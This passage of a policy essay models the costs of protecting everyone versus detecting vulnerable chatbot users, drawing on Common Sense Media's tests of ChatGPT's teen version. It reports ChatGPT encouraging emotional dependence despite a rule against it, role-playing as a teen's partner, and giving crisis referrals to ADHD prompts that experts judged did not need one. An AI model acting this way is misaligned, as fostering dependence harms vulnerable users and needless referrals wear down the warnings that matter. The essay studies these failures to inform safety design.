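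ChatGPT seems to have moved away from this. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares replies to the same prompts before and after OpenAI relaunched the teenage version in August. When psychiatrists had judged that a prompt warranted a crisis resource, nearly all the earlier replies contained a question, often about the user's immediate safety, but only 13% of the later replies contained one.

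Restricting the nutritionist to protect the 15-year-old is not paternalism in either sense, because the restriction is for someone else's benefit. The nutritionist's complaint is about the burden they bear for another person's safety.

### Comparing the costs

A simple model compares the average harm per user under the two policies. As before, π is the base rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *t* its specificity. Let *M* be the harm from missing a vulnerable user, *R* the harm from restricting someone needlessly (called *A* in the earlier formula for age prediction) and *K* the privacy harm to each user from detection.

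If the company protects everyone, the only cost is the restriction of people who aren't vulnerable:

(1 − π)*R*.

If it uses a detector, it misses some vulnerable users, restricts some other people by mistake and reduces everyone's privacy:

π(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − π)(1 − *t*)*R* + *K*.

Universal protection is cheaper when

π(1 − *s*)*M* + *K* > (1 − π)*tR*.

Protecting everyone works better than detecting some if the harm to the people the detector misses, plus the loss of privacy, outweighs the burden of the restrictions that detection spares everyone else.

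Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 10% of users are minors and the detector has 88% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Setting *R* to 1 expresses the other harms as multiples of the harm from one needless restriction. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

If missing a minor is 10 times as bad as restricting an adult, the harm from missed minors is 0.1 × 0.12 × 10 = 0.12. Detection is then better unless *K* exceeds 0.735, which would mean that being analysed bothers the average user almost three-quarters as much as being restricted. If missing a minor is 100 times as bad, the harm from missed minors is 1.2, and detection is worse even if *K* is zero. When *K* is zero, the two policies are equally harmful at an *M* of about 71.

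However, a company that thought missing a minor was 100 times as bad would change its threshold to flag more people. The next table applies both values of *M* to the trade-off from the earlier example, leaving out the loss of privacy.

| Policy | Cost per user if *M* = 10 | Cost per user if *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that misses 12% of minors and flags 5% of adults | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Detector that misses 6% and flags 10% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
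| Detector that misses 3% and flags 17% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Protecting everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the lowest of these thresholds, detection works better than protecting everyone at *M* = 100 unless *K* exceeds about 0.44. Universal protection is the same as using a detector whose threshold is so low that it flags everybody. So if detection did not reduce privacy and the company chose the threshold well, detection could never do worse than protecting everyone.

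In this model, the case for universal protection depends largely on *K*. The formula has no separate term for the exploitation that a flag makes possible, so *K* must also include that. Nobody seems to have measured *K*. It should be small for a detector that changes one reply and stores nothing, and larger for one that keeps a permanent record of who has been suicidal.

Detection can also work worse than universal protection if it misses too many people at any practical threshold. The table assumes that minors' and adults' scores follow bell curves, but a teenager using a parent's account may look exactly like an adult. Suppose half of all minors gave an adult's birth date and the predictor caught none of them, just as it caught none of Common Sense Media's test accounts. Even if the predictor never flagged an adult by mistake, universal protection would work better whenever *M* was above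 18.

### Does protective mode work?

The biggest assumption in the model is that protective mode prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share *e* of it, then *M* in the inequality becomes *eM*. This weakens the case for universal protection, because failing to detect a vulnerable user matters less if the protection wouldn't have helped much.

It also means that protecting nobody may be the best of the three policies. At *M* = 10, protecting everyone prevents harm worth 1 × *e* per user but imposes a burden of 0.9 in needless restrictions, so it is worse than doing nothing if the mode prevents less than 90% of the harm. The detector with 88% sensitivity prevents harm worth 0.88 × *e* and imposes a burden of only 0.045 plus *K*. If it does no harm to privacy (*K* = 0), it is worth using even if the mode prevents just over 5% of the harm.

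There seems to be no published estimate of *e* for any chatbot. Common Sense Media's tests of the teenage version come closest. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| Share of replies that | Before the August relaunch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
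| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

These results are mixed, and we can't estimate *e* from them. Both rounds used teenage accounts, so they compare an older protective mode with a newer one. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between. To estimate *e*, someone would have to send the same prompts to the adult version and then find out whether the difference in replies made real teenagers safer.

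The results do show that *e* depends on the kind of harm. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play on teenage accounts, and it generally didn't give testers eating-restriction plans or methods of self-harm. It was much less reliable at connecting someone in a crisis with help. A single value of *M* or *R* hides similar differences, for example between missing a 13-year-old and missing someone a week away from turning 18. The model also assumes that restricted users stay, but some would move to a chatbot with fewer rules.

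### Banning manipulation for everyone

A company could combine the two policies, banning manipulation for all users and using detection only for limits on content. For the ban, *R* is close to zero, because hardly anyone is worse off when a chatbot can't use their money troubles to sell them a warranty. The inequality then favours universal protection for almost any values of the other terms.

If the age predictor missed the 15-year-old, she might still get a crash diet, but not a sales pitch aimed at her insecurity. The ban on such pitches would also protect someone having a bad Monday, whom a detector probably wouldn't flag. The company would still need a flag to apply the content limits, ideally one that could only tighten the rules.

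Some changes are so easy to make for everyone that detecting who needs them is hardly worth the trouble. During one test conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the user preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the user to rate the app. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to stop such requests from interrupting a crisis. OpenAI could do this with a distress classifier, or it could stop interrupting anyone in the middle of a conversation. The second option would lose OpenAI some feedback, but it would also help people in distress whom a classifier missed.

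The technology columnist Mike Elgan would like adults to get much more of the teenage version of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), he argues that by launching it, OpenAI admitted it knew how to make its chatbot less harmful and chose not to do so for adults. Some of the teenage rules would transfer easily, such as those against encouraging emotional dependence. Others would block things some adults want, such as a character who expresses feelings in a role-played love story. The launch by itself doesn't prove that OpenAI considers the adult version harmful, since the same feature can suit an adult and harm a 13-year-old.

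Extending a ban to a billion users achieves little if the model doesn't follow it. Despite the teenage rule on emotional dependence, ChatGPT answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much. It gave this answer both before and after the relaunch.

Manipulation is also hard to define. A discount on a popular item is ordinary marketing, yet Niantic's discounts are part of what Helberger and colleagues object to. A list of banned practices would be easier to enforce than a general ban, but companies would look for practices that weren't on it. The Transformative Private Law post on reform also points out that making individual sales fairer doesn't change a business model that depends on extracting value from users.

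### Protection triggered by topic

A chatbot can also respond to what someone asks about, whoever they are. It could give the same reply to anyone who asked how to live on almost no food, perhaps explaining in detail when fasting becomes dangerous and asking what the diet was for. This would reach the 15-year-old who gave an adult's birth date, as well as the 19-year-old with anorexia whom an age check would miss. The software has to classify the message, but it doesn't have to decide anything about the person or keep the result.

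Much of a universal protective mode would be triggered by topic anyway, because a limit on diet content changes nothing until somebody asks about dieting. It would therefore affect fewer people than the simple model suggests. If 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million adult users ask about a restricted topic, the rule affects 45 million people, as many as the detector in the worked example flags by mistake. But many of the people affected by the topic rule would have a good reason to ask, and they would include most of the nutritionists, nurses and crime writers. A topic trigger is therefore best suited to mild responses, such as a warning or a question.

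Common Sense Media's results suggest that ChatGPT's crisis referrals vary a good deal by topic and don't always match the need. After the relaunch, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of them warranted one. Where the experts did think a resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of its replies about suicide and self-harm but only 3% of those about depression. One unnecessary referral does little harm, but the testers worried that teenagers who see many of them will have stopped reading them by the time one matters.

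Risky messages can also easily get past triggers that depend on wording. ChatGPT turned down romantic statements such as "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. Another tester, posing as a 13-year-old who self-harmed, asked how to sharpen knives and said it was for cooking. A trigger for self-harm might not react to that question, and a trigger for any mention of knives would also send helpline numbers to people who only wanted to cook.

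Some harms aren't tied to a topic. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts the harms in a child-safety test called CAREBench by whether they concern the user's state or the intent behind a request. A predator's request for help in gaining a child's trust falls under intent, which the request itself often reveals. Emotional dependence on a chatbot concerns the user's state, and a lonely teenager could become dependent through hundreds of conversations about football without ever setting off a topic trigger.

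### Settings people choose

A setting that users turn on themselves, such as the gentler replies mentioned earlier, avoids most needless restriction without inferring who is vulnerable. Its value therefore depends mainly on how many vulnerable people turn it on.

Let *u* be the share of vulnerable users who turn the setting on. If the setting works perfectly and nobody else uses it, the loss per user is π(1 − *u*)*M*. With 10% of users vulnerable and *M* = 10, this is 1 − *u*, so the setting beats protecting everyone once more than 10% of vulnerable users choose it. It beats the detector with 88% sensitivity at about 84% uptake if detection does no privacy harm, or 54% if *K* is 0.3. At *M* = 100, it beats universal protection only above 91% uptake.

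Actual uptake may well be far lower. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media's research institute, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky say that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They base this mainly on social media and give no figures. They also say that outsiders don't know how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts. Users who need protection may be especially unlikely to choose it. The 15-year-old wants the diet, so she has no reason to switch on a setting that would keep it from her.

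Even families who link their accounts may not get the alerts they expect. Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert within OpenAI's target of one hour.

On two older accounts, the testers sent hundreds of prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and each account produced two alerts. The earlier pair arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the later pair arrived within an hour. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. This requirement may explain some of the failures, but some of the new accounts had been linked for longer.

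A nudge may not change much either. When testers asked ChatGPT to do homework with Study Mode off, it suggested the tutoring mode in 91% of cases but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the relaunch, it had completed about 80% of them. The testers were trying to get the work done, so this doesn't show how many real pupils would take the suggestion.

A company can avoid low uptake by turning the protection on for everyone and letting people turn it off. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor until it has verified that they are an adult. This would protect the 15-year-old whatever birth date she gave, but adults who wanted the ordinary version would have to prove their age. For protections unrelated to age, a single click could be enough to turn them off. That would suit the woman with depression, but someone in a crisis could turn them off too.

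Sometimes someone other than the user chooses the safety settings. *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for older people, proposes rules that carers and institutions can edit. A care home might limit help with financial decisions, for example, while a relative might care more about falls and medication. The chatbot then doesn't have to infer that a user is old, because the staff or relative already know. But a resident may be able to manage her own money, and she doesn't choose the setting.

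The child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) agreed that chatbots should direct young people to people they can trust, rather than refusing to answer or trying to provide the support themselves. But the paper warns that a guardian who monitors a child's account could be the one harming the child. Common Sense Media's testers invented teenagers for their tests, including a 14-year-old girl living with an abusive father. If ChatGPT had sent an alert about her, he would presumably have received it.
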